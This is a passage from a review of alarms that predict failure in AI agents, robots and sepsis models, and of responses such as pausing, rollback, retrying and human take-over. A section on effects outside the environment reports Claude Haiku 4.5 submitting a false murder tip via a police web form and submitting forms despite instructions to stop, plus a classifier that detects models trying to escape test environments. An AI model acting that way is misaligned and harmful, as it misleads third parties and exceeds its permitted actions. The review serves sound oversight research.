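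An alarm of this kind would come too late. In the unfamiliar veins, failed runs of Task A ended only 8.4% of the way along the route, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so the guidewire apparently got stuck near the start, in almost the same place each time. At its maximum speed of 40 millimetres per second, the wire would need almost five seconds to cover the remaining distance of about 190 millimetres, but the median alarm came 3.6 seconds before the end. If these runs were timeouts and the wire was already near its final position when the alarm sounded, they could no longer succeed within the limit. An overseer who had noticed the stuck wire after ten seconds would have had another 50 seconds to pull it back and try again.

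This argument doesn't apply to runs that ended in a wrong branch, where knowing the elapsed time would not help and the predictor must have used the position of the wire. The study does not report how many failures were of each kind. It also did not restart any runs to look for a point of no return, so its lead times show only how far the warning preceded the recorded end of a failed run.

### Physical runs and automatic withdrawal

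The team also 3D-printed both sets of veins and ran the robot through them under X-ray imaging, five times for each combination. Fourteen of the 20 runs succeeded (70%, with a 95% interval of 48 to 86%). In one failure, the device entered the jugular vein on the wrong side of the neck, and in the other five it got stuck.

The predicted risk rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs. In successful runs of Task A, the average risk was above the warning threshold for much of the later part of the run, and in those of Task B it rose to about 40 to 60%. An overseer would have seen many needless warnings, but the study reports no detection rate, false-alarm rate or lead time for the physical runs.

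Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that the wire's movement, the timing and the measured positions differed from those in the simulation. On Task A, failed physical runs also got much further, covering 84 to 88% of the route on average, compared with 8 to 14% in simulation. A predictor that had partly learned to track elapsed time would also behave like this, because successful physical runs took 85 to 188 seconds on average, several times as long as the simulated ones.

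The physical robot's controller also overrode the policy when the predicted risk stayed above 0.80 for six steps in a row, commanding the guidewire to withdraw at full speed for ten steps. The researchers mapped where these withdrawals began in the unfamiliar veins, but they made no matching runs without withdrawal. Withdrawal may therefore have rescued some of the 14 successful runs and caused some of the six failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting whether withdrawal raises the success rate from 70% to 90%, they would need about 60 runs with it and 60 without.

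Acting on the alarm also makes the predictor harder to assess. As with the flagged sepsis patients who survived, a success after an alarm may mean that the alarm was false or that the response worked. *ReAP* avoided this problem in its tests on a real robot by recording alarms without acting on them. Robertshaw and colleagues describe the withdrawal rule as a proof of concept and call for a comparison between an operator working alone, an operator who receives warnings, and an automatic response.

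### A reporting recipe

To show whether an alarm leaves enough time to act, a study should report:

1. The event to which it measures lead, how it located that event, and separate results for runs that timed out.
2. The alarm rule and the share of successful runs in which the alarm sounded. The researchers should fix the rule on separate runs before they measure any lead.
3. The share of all failed runs with a lead above each of several delays, with misses and late alarms counted as failures to warn in time.
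4. The median and interquartile range over all failed runs, in both steps and seconds, after subtracting the time the monitor takes to compute its answer.
5. The number of failures behind each figure, and confidence intervals based on whole runs, tasks or patients, depending on what the result is meant to cover.
6. The warning horizon used in training, and the results of the same test for an alarm that sounds at a fixed time in every run.
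7. The lead to the point of no return for at least a sample of failed runs, wherever the researchers can restart them, using runs in which nobody acted on the alarm.

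## What happens after the alarm: stopping, undoing and correcting

An early alarm can prevent a failure only if the overseer responds to it. The response may rescue a failing run, make no difference, or ruin a run that would have succeeded. The value of an early-warning system therefore depends on both how early the alarm comes and how well the response works.

### The responses and what they need

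| Response | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent waits while somebody checks its next action | A situation that does not get worse in the meantime |
| Abort | The run ends | A safe place to stop, and somebody to redo the task |
| Backup policy | Another controller takes over | A controller that works from the states in which the alarm sounds |
| Rollback and retry | The agent returns to an earlier state and tries again | Saved states, and an agent that acts differently the second time |
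| Warning | The agent learns that it may be failing | An agent that makes good use of the warning |
| Handover | A person takes over | Someone who is free, understands the situation and has time to act |

Pausing suits software agents best, because files stay as they are while the agent waits, although prices can change and login sessions can expire. A robot arm swinging a box at full speed cannot pause in this way, and in the PREFAIL tests even an emergency stop failed to save the load after a certain moment. Doctors cannot pause a patient either, since withholding a drug is itself a treatment decision. Aborting can also do damage if the agent has finished only one of two linked operations, such as deleting old records but not yet writing the new ones.

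A backup policy takes over when a run is already going wrong, so its success rate in ordinary conditions is a poor guide to how well it will work. In the RESCUE experiments, the recovery script increased the number of recoverable runs with one policy but reduced it with a weaker one. Robertshaw and colleagues did not test whether their catheter robot's automatic withdrawal was better than letting the policy continue. A person may do much better than the policy, as the human operator did in FailPoint-X, but that operator was already at the controls.

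### Recoveries against disruptions

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition for when intervening raises the success rate. Suppose an agent attempts the same tasks twice, once alone and once with an overseer that intervenes when an alarm sounds. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone. The intervention turns a share r of those failures into successes (the recovery rate) and a share d of the successes into failures (the disruption rate, not the delay *d* of earlier sections). The success rate therefore changes by

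p · r − (1 − p) · d

This is positive when p · r is greater than d − p · d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives

p > d / (r + d)

If r and d are equal, intervening helps only an agent that fails more than half its tasks. For an agent that fails one task in ten, r has to be more than nine times d.

The quality of the alarm affects both rates. If luck plays no part, r is the detection rate multiplied by the share of flagged failures that the response rescues, and d is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the share of flagged successes that it ruins. For example, suppose an alarm flags 90% of failures and 5% of successes, and the response rescues 20% of the flagged failures and ruins 30% of the flagged successes. Then r is 18%, d is 1.5%, and intervening helps if the agent fails more than 7.7% of its tasks. If the alarm flags 30% of successes instead, the threshold rises to 33%.

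### A critic with an AUROC of 0.94

To test interventions on live agents, Vasudev and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model as a critic. It learned from 7,636 steps of recorded runs, each labelled by whether the run succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen.

The critic then monitored three agents, built on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. Whenever it estimated the probability of failure at above 0.6, the system intervened in one of two ways. A rollback undid the agent's latest action and let it choose again. A warning let the action stand but added a message saying that the action might lead to failure and the agent should reconsider. Each task allowed 15 actions and three interventions. Vasudev and colleagues tried both interventions with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, making four variants.

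The experiments used 100 questions from HotPotQA (each requiring facts from several articles), 30 assistant tasks from GAIA, and 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Model | Agent alone | With interventions (worst to best variant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7 to 54.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 to 70.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7 to 38.5 |
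| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9 to 14.5 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 to 31.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2 to 16.7 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9 to 8.6 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4 to 15.8 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 to 16.6 |

MiniMax's score on HotPotQA fell by about 26 percentage points even with the best variant. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld with the warning. Vasudev and colleagues treat that gain as directional evidence because it is close to the smallest effect their test could detect, while the large losses are well beyond chance.

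They conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how agents respond to correction. I think the evidence that accuracy matters less is weaker than the AUROC suggests. The held-out steps came from only 21 tasks, so the critic may have scored well largely by telling hard tasks from easy ones, like some of the monitors trained on logs. In live use it raised many false alarms. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen alone answered 58 correctly, but the critic triggered at least three interventions on 78 questions, which must include at least 36 of those 58. Qwen's success rate was 57% alone, 51% with the critic at the same threshold, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps.

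A calculation that assumes a perfect alarm gives better support for their conclusion. If the system had rolled back only on HotPotQA questions that the agent failed without intervention, success would have risen by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Dividing these gains by the failure rates gives recovery rates of 18%, 16% and 11%. Even with a perfect alarm, more than four in five failures would have remained.

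A more informative warning didn't reliably help. When the agent's own model wrote a warning specific to the task, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 50% with the standard warning to 54%, still below the 57% it reached without a warning. MiniMax's success rate fell from 37% to 25%.

### A pilot of 50 tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring p, r and d on 50 to 100 tasks before deploying an intervention. In their ALFWorld pilot, Qwen alone failed about 89% of 50 tasks. Rollback recovered about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes, so the threshold was

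0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%

Since 89% is above 82%, the pilot predicted a gain. The size of the gain follows from the first formula:

0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047, or 4.7 points

Rollback turned more than half of the agent's successes into failures, but it still gained 1.1 to 2.1 points across all 202 tasks because the agent had so few successes to lose.

The disruption rate is the weak point because it rests on so little data. The percentages are consistent with nine disruptions among 16 successful runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 77%. With r fixed at 12%, the threshold could then be anywhere from 73% to 87%. For a reliable agent, r is the harder rate to estimate, because an agent that fails 2% of its tasks will fail only about once in a pilot of 50.

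The condition is arithmetic, so it always holds for the runs used to calculate p, r and d. Its forecasts for later tasks depend on those rates staying the same. Vasudev and colleagues tested this only within ALFWorld, and they expect estimates from one kind of task to carry over poorly to another.

### Harm from intervening at the first steps

Every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues found came from an intervention in the first two steps of a run that was already correct. One question asked for the Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" or a Westerner. Without intervention, Qwen immediately answered "gweilo". After three interventions, it answered in Chinese characters instead of the English form the question required. Qwen also had the answer to a question about which *Roseanne* star appears in *Scream 2*, but an intervention prompted it to search, the search triggered another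 intervention, and it ran out of steps without answering. With interventions, MiniMax left 46.1% of HotPotQA questions unanswered, up from 3.3%.

They therefore suggest not intervening in the first two steps, which recovers two to three points. Their ALFWorld results show that waiting can also remove the benefit of intervening. When they allowed interventions only late in a run, Qwen's success rate was 5.8% with the warning, the same as without it, and 4.3% with rollback. Early interventions helped where the agent was usually wrong but did harm where it was usually right. A fixed waiting period would also suit the coding agents of Shen and colleagues poorly, because their chances of success often fell furthest before their first edit.

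### Unequal costs

The balance counts all failures alike, which is wrong for an agent that can do permanent harm, because safely stopping its run is a gain even though the task remains undone. Counting failures this way is reasonable for quiz questions, where a wrong answer is as useless as a missing one.

Let B be the cost of leaving a task unfinished and H the extra cost of permanent harm. Suppose every failing run would do such harm if left alone. The intervention rescues a share r of these runs completely, saving B + H each, and stops a further share s before the harm, saving H each. It also disrupts a share d of the succeeding runs, which then end harmlessly but unfinished at a cost of B each. Intervening pays if

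p · [ r · (B + H) + s · H ] > (1 − p) · d · B

or, solved for the failure rate,

p > dB / [ dB + r(B + H) + sH ]

With H = 0, B cancels and the condition is again p > d/(r + d).

For example, take an agent that edits customer records and corrupts one permanently in 5% of its runs. An unfinished task costs €20, because an employee has to do it by hand, and a corrupted record costs a further €400. An alarm stops 80% of the failing runs in time and 10% of the succeeding ones, and every stop is final. In 1,000 runs:

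| | No alarm | Abort on alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 950 | 855 |
| Safely stopped failures | 0 | 40 |
| Needlessly stopped runs | 0 | 95 |
| Corrupted records | 50 | 10 |
| Total cost | €21,000 | €6,900 |

The success rate falls from 95% to 85.5%, and the company saves €14,100. Aborting never completes a task, so r is zero and the original condition would rule out aborting at any failure rate below 100%. With these costs, aborting saves money whenever the agent fails more than 0.6% of the time. At a failure rate of 5%, it saves money as long as the permanent harm costs more than €47.50.

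Only actionable alarms count towards s. If half of the 40 stops came after the record was corrupted, the saving would fall to €6,100, although the detection rate would still be 80%. The right-hand side also grows if stopping can corrupt a record. Pausing for a check could reduce it, since a false alarm would then take a few minutes of somebody's time instead of ending the task.

### Comparing both choices from the same state

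Comparing a single run with interventions to a single run without them mixes the effect of the interventions with luck. For Qwen on HotPotQA, always picking the better of two unassisted runs would have raised the success rate from 57% to 68%. So in about 11 of 100 tasks, a second unassisted run succeeds where the first failed, and on average it fails in about as many where the first succeeded. In the set of 100 questions described above, the runs with rollback had seven recoveries and 11 disruptions, so luck may account for much of both counts.

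Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, avoid this by splitting each run into two copies. They ran Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld tasks, always choosing the model's most likely output so that only the intervention could make the copies differ. A quarter of the way through each run, they replaced the agent's observation with the one from two actions earlier. After zero, one, two or four more actions, one copy carried on as before, while the other performed a "refresh", an extra look around that returns the current observation.

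They also tried the refresh on runs in which the agent had received the correct observation all along. The counts for an immediate refresh, over 106 tasks, show how much an average can hide:

| Observation | Failures rescued | Successes ruined | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |

The confidence intervals for both changes include zero. On the 93 of these tasks that the agent completed without interference, the refresh did better with an outdated observation than with a correct one, by 14 points when it came immediately, 18 after one action, 15 after two and 14 after four. A short delay therefore made little difference here, although the uncertainty of about 11 points either way could hide a moderate effect. An outdated observation doesn't change the household itself, so the agent may need several actions to turn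 it into lasting damage, whereas an error that deletes a file does its damage immediately.

In a separate test after four actions, the refresh rescued ten tasks. Eight of those also succeeded when the agent looked around but never saw the result, so the refresh didn't work mainly by giving the agent new information. The extra step alone may have broken a repetitive pattern, but Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

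They then used the paired runs to train a policy that decides when to refresh. It estimates the probability that the observation is wrong, the probability p₀ of success without a refresh, and the probability p₁ of success with one. It scores the refresh as

(1 − p₀) · p₁ − λ · p₀ · (1 − p₁)

The first term is large when the run will probably fail alone and succeed with help, and the second is large when it will probably succeed alone and fail with help. With λ = 1, the score is p₁ − p₀. Xiao and colleagues set λ to 2, which makes the policy less likely to intervene in a run that is going well. The policy refreshes at most once per run, and only if the observation is probably wrong, the predicted risk of failure is above a minimum, and the score is not negative.

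On 75 new tasks, each tried under four observation conditions, the success rate rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, with 11 rescues and two disruptions. The policy never intervened when the observation was correct. A simpler policy, which refreshed about as often but looked only for wrong observations, gained 2 percentage points, with six rescues and no disruptions. This difference is too small to show that predicting the effect of the response works better than detecting the error. Three quarters of the test runs contained a deliberate error, so the average gain would be smaller in ordinary use.

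### Retrying after the run has ended

An overseer can also let the agent finish and then decide whether to start again. Li and colleagues compared this with correcting the agent during the run. They used research tasks, where an agent's confidence predicts failure well only at the end. In the runs with correction, the agent stopped to reflect and replan whenever its confidence fell below 80%. In the runs with restarts, the agent finished its answer and, if its final confidence was below 90%, started again with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong, up to a limit of ten attempts.

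Across two models and three sets of questions, retrying gave higher accuracy than reflection for a similar number of steps, and accuracy kept rising with further attempts. Reflection did worse partly because it relied on the weaker signal from the middle of the run. It can also interrupt an agent that was about to change its approach anyway.

Retrying could also gain more than rollback in the HotPotQA experiment. A perfect choice between two finished runs would have gained 6.7 to 11 points, compared with 4.0 to 7.7 for rollback with a perfect alarm. But Vasudev and colleagues' critic was far from perfect. When two runs of the same question disagreed, it preferred the correct one in seven of 11 cases for GLM and two of eight for Qwen.

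An agent that only searches the web and reads pages leaves nothing to clean up, so a failed attempt wastes only time. If an agent changes things, starting again requires a way to reset them, and the agent may already have done the harm by the end of the run.

### Restoring the environment and the agent's context

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent that works on files go back part of the way. At every decision, the system saves the files in the agent's workspace and the agent's context, meaning the instructions, outputs and tool results it has received so far. When the agent judges that it can make no further progress, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what it has learned. The system restores the files and context together, then adds the note.

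Zhuang and colleagues tested rewinding on 82 engineering assignments, each with five to 12 requirements. After every submission, a program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent, and a run ended in failure when the same requirement was reported five times in a row. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments without rewinding and 87.8% with it. In a stricter comparison, they took 50 runs that had already failed in this way and restarted each from an identical copy with a prompt to try something different. Carrying on without rewinding rescued 8% of the runs, and rewinding rescued 30%.

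Removing parts of the system shows how much depends on restoring everything:

| Version | Completed assignments |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than not rewinding at all. If only the context is rewound, the agent works among changes that its context no longer records. If the agent keeps no note of the mistake, it is likely to repeat it.

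In one assignment, the agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images and catalogue a collection of files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. With the wrong setting, the cataloguing program overwrote them with valid images. If the agent carried on, it could make new malformed files but not recover the original contents. Restarting from the beginning restored the files each time but discarded the repairs, and the agent never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. Rewinding to just before the cataloguing step restored the files and kept the repairs, and the agent then finished.

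Overwriting the files was a point of no return for an agent that could only go forward. A saved copy made it possible to restore them, so even an alarm raised after the overwrite would have been useful. This also explains why restarting works less well on command-line tasks than in research. On TerminalBench, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 78.7% of tasks by carrying on, 70.8% by restarting with notes from earlier attempts and 83.1% by rewinding.

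These agents had an unusually good alarm, because the checking program reported that they had failed and on which requirement. When there is only a risk estimate, someone still has to decide whether to go back and how far. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a second instance of the language model decides. It reviews the run when the agent asks for help, and otherwise every four to eight steps, sooner if the run looks doubtful. If it decides to roll back, it first narrows the error down to a stretch of the run. It then looks within that stretch for the latest saved state without the obstacle, to keep as much good work as possible.

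The system also separates lasting knowledge from claims about the agent's current situation. After a rollback, a note that a cupboard contains a key is still useful, but a note that the agent is holding the key is now false. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 had a success rate of 67.9% without recovery. Rollback alone raised this to 69.4%, notes alone to 70.5%, and the two together to 76.8%.

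More rollbacks didn't mean more successes. The full system used 0.92 rollbacks per task. With reviews at fixed intervals, it used 1.17 and success fell to 69.0%. GA-Rollback, an earlier method, used about three per task and succeeded on only 53.5% of tasks, well below the agent with no recovery.

### Effects outside the agent's environment

Zhuang and colleagues note that no such system can undo network requests or calls to outside services. Once a message or an order has been sent, pausing or aborting can only prevent further ones. Rolling back restores only the agent's side, and the agent may send the message again because its context now ends before the first one was sent. A backup policy, a warned agent or a person can still try to repair the damage with a new action, such as cancelling the order or asking for a record to be deleted, but whether this works depends on whoever runs the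 other system.

Anthropic described several cases of this kind in an October 2026 report on its Claude models. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a tip through the page's form, claiming to have seen someone nearby who matched the description. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

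Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and only then stopped the automated testing process, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. It told the police on 7 October. Stopping the process prevented further tips, but Anthropic could not remove this one from the police records by changing anything on its own computers. The harm stayed small because the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

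In another evaluation, the instructions did tell Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission. Search Engine Journal reports that it still submitted real forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. An overseer who waited for the agent to announce its final step would also have been too late, so it is safer to hold any click that might submit a form.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations and adding tools that detect and block unsafe web actions. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, these tools blocked every reported case in a test. This result doesn't show what share of new cases the tools would detect or how many harmless actions they would block.

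Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier safeguard that uses a classifier to detect when a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The safeguard then blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If the classifier recognises the attempt, the block is in time even if the person responds slowly.

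## Human supervisors as receivers of alarms

When no program can block a dangerous action, a person has to respond to the alarm before the point of no return. The delay *d* then depends largely on how fast that person responds. An alarm that comes ten seconds before the point of no return is too late for someone who takes two seconds to look up, six to work out what has happened, one to choose a response and three to carry it out, a total of twelve seconds.

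### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured this delay most thoroughly in partly automated cars, which hand control back to the driver when they reach their limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. Each study measured the time from the alarm, or from the hazard itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average over 520 sets of conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

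Much of this spread reflects how much time the drivers had. In the slowest condition, they saw a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over, so those who responded slowly may have been able to respond faster. People therefore use up part of any extra lead time.

The table gives the average change in take-over time when researchers varied one condition and kept the others the same. The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of alarm each come from five or fewer studies.

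| Condition | Change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Alarm could be anticipated | −0.54 s |
| Any alarm, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second take-over, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual alarm only | −1.41 s |

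These conditions affect different stages of the response. A sound helps a driver who is looking elsewhere to notice the alarm, traffic makes the decision harder, and a phone in the hand delays the action. The effect of practice also suggests the averages are too optimistic for real use, because in 92 of the 129 studies the same drivers went through several conditions, whereas an overseer may face a first alarm after months without one.

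A safe deadline has to allow for slow responders as well as average ones. Suppose take-over times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. Then 35% of drivers take longer than 2.9 seconds, the shortest median lead in the simulated catheter runs, and 19% take longer than 3.6 seconds, the longest median lead. For 99% of drivers to respond in time, the alarm would have to come 6.6 seconds ahead. The real tail may be longer, because the averages leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues say that their results can't establish how much time is safe.

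A later analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, also found that drivers respond faster when there is an alarm and more slowly when they have more time. Contrary to Zhang and colleagues, it found that drivers respond faster in heavier traffic and more slowly to urgent requests. Faster responses were also associated with harder braking, sharper swerving and moderately more crashes. Dangerous situations may cause both the quick responses and the crashes, but a driver who grabs the wheel within a second may not have understood the road ahead.

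### How people interrupt software agents

People who supervise coding agents mostly correct them after a turn has ended. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted 4.5% of the agent's turns and objected to the result of another 45.7% after the turn had ended. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

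The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and 90% ended within a minute and a half. Someone who needs half a minute to see what is wrong would be too late to interrupt most turns. That hardly matters if the agent has edited a file that the developer can restore, but a great deal if it has sent a message. One turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

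Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often, so they rely more on noticing trouble themselves. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5% to 9% of turns. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but 65% also wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

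Supervisors can find it harder to understand a problem than to notice it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained defects that produced no error message. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they often didn't run the test that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on all tasks, although they found far more defects on some than on others. An alarm that only prompts a supervisor to check a faulty run could therefore lead them to approve it with more confidence than before.

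Supervisors also need time to decide and act. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a team of agents that translated six programs from C to Rust. The agents asked for help 125 times. Another program handled 96 requests, and the human user handled the other 29 in roughly five minutes each, about two and a half hours in total. At that rate, all 125 would have taken the user more than ten hours. Five minutes is also 15 times the median turn length in the SWE-chat data, so the agent would have to wait for the answer.

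Two agents that are almost equally accurate can need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably, the system that needed less review was better at recognizing its own errors.

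### Why false alarms cost more than the interruption

A false alarm takes up a supervisor's time and makes them less likely to respond promptly to the next alarm. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and the supervisor responds in time to 90% of its alarms, which prevents 72% of failures. Lowering the alarm threshold raises detection to 95%. If the extra false alarms reduce timely responses to 60%, the supervisor prevents only 57% of failures.

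*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model. The model, from a large supplier of hospital records software, alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis. In an earlier test, only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Covid patients were filling the hospital at the time, so staff had less time to respond even to correct alerts.

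Software agents' requests for approval have a similar effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. These users had removed themselves as supervisors, so nobody would have received even a correct warning.

Supervisors can also start approving out of habit while still nominally checking. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Among those whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% approved more and the rest approved less. For 241 reviewers of code by GitHub's Copilot, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points. Better code could explain some of this, but the reviewers' comments also showed less effort, which the paper presents as evidence of habituation. None of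 these field studies varied the number of false alarms at random, so they can't establish how much each additional false alarm reduces later responses.

### Sepsis alerts as a test of alarm and response together

Sepsis alerts are the best-documented case in which people act on a learned risk estimate. These alerts reach staff during treatment, unlike the dead-end flags calculated from old records. The outcome therefore depends on the staff as well as the model.

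*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* recounts a test on 38,455 hospital stays in which the first version of the Epic sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 and caught 33% of sepsis cases. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives the model's accuracy as 87% over all the data, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. If these figures are AUROCs, the last is barely better than chance. The model seems to have learned partly from signs that doctors were already worried, so even some of its correct alerts may have given them no new information.

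*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the analysis counted only warnings that came before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. The threshold at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale across the four systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different detection rate.

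The 60% also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model gives no reliable score at that stage. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the detection rate there to 42%.

In detected cases, the median alert came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system. Whether that is enough time depends on how quickly staff respond. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* gives response times for a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and doctors. Staff had evaluated 53% of its alerts after one hour, 73% after three hours and 89% eventually. If staff responded that quickly to alerts with a lead of 1.9 hours, they would not yet have evaluated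 between 27% and 47% of them when the patient met the criteria. The point of no return could come before or after the patient meets the criteria, and none of these studies measured it.

The next table compares the systems, though they differ in their patients, their definitions of sepsis and the way researchers counted alerts.

| | Epic, first version | Epic, second version | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
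| Cases detected | 33% | 60%, by choice of threshold | 82% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 12% | 13–26% | 38% of evaluated alerts |
| Response by staff | 13% acknowledged in one health system | not reported | 89% evaluated |

Staff responded far more often to the system whose alerts were more often correct. One would expect this if false alarms reduce trust, but the hospitals also differed in training, workload and support. TREWS also gave up some lead time for its accuracy. At the hospital described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it sent alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction.

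The second Epic version still produces many false alarms because sepsis is rare and the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing the model for eight hours after each alert greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the same model, reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay is counted once and 0.62 when every prediction is counted. The second method gave about 24 false alerts for each correct one.

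### Did the alerts save lives?

The strongest evidence that prompt responses to alarms help patients comes from the TREWS study of 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one confirmed it in that time, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

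*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes this as a trial that showed reduced mortality. But nobody assigned clinicians at random to respond early or late, and the two groups of patients may have differed from the start. For example, suppose a prompt response has no effect on mortality. Of 1,000 patients, 500 have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and 500 have a confusing mixture of illnesses and a 25% risk. Clinicians respond promptly to 80% of the typical patients and 60% of the others. Mortality is then 3.6 points lower among patients with a prompt response (16.4% versus 20.0%), only because that group has a larger share of typical patients.

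Adjustment removes such a difference only if the records contain whatever made the patients hard to diagnose. Prompt responses may also be more common on well-staffed wards, which could give better care in other ways. Unless the researchers exclude early deaths, timing can also create a bias, because a patient who dies an hour after the alert has had less time to receive a prompt confirmation.

Even if prompt treatment caused all of the reduction, the comparison wouldn't isolate what the alert contributed, because every patient in it had an alert. Some clinicians who confirmed the alert quickly might have recognised sepsis just as quickly without it.

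A randomised trial avoids these problems by assigning the alert to patients or wards at random. The researchers then compare outcomes for everyone in the two groups, including patients whose alerts staff ignored. The difference measures the combined effect of the alarm and the human response, which is what a hospital needs to know before buying a system. Randomising whole wards also stops staff from applying what they learn from the alerts to patients in the comparison group.

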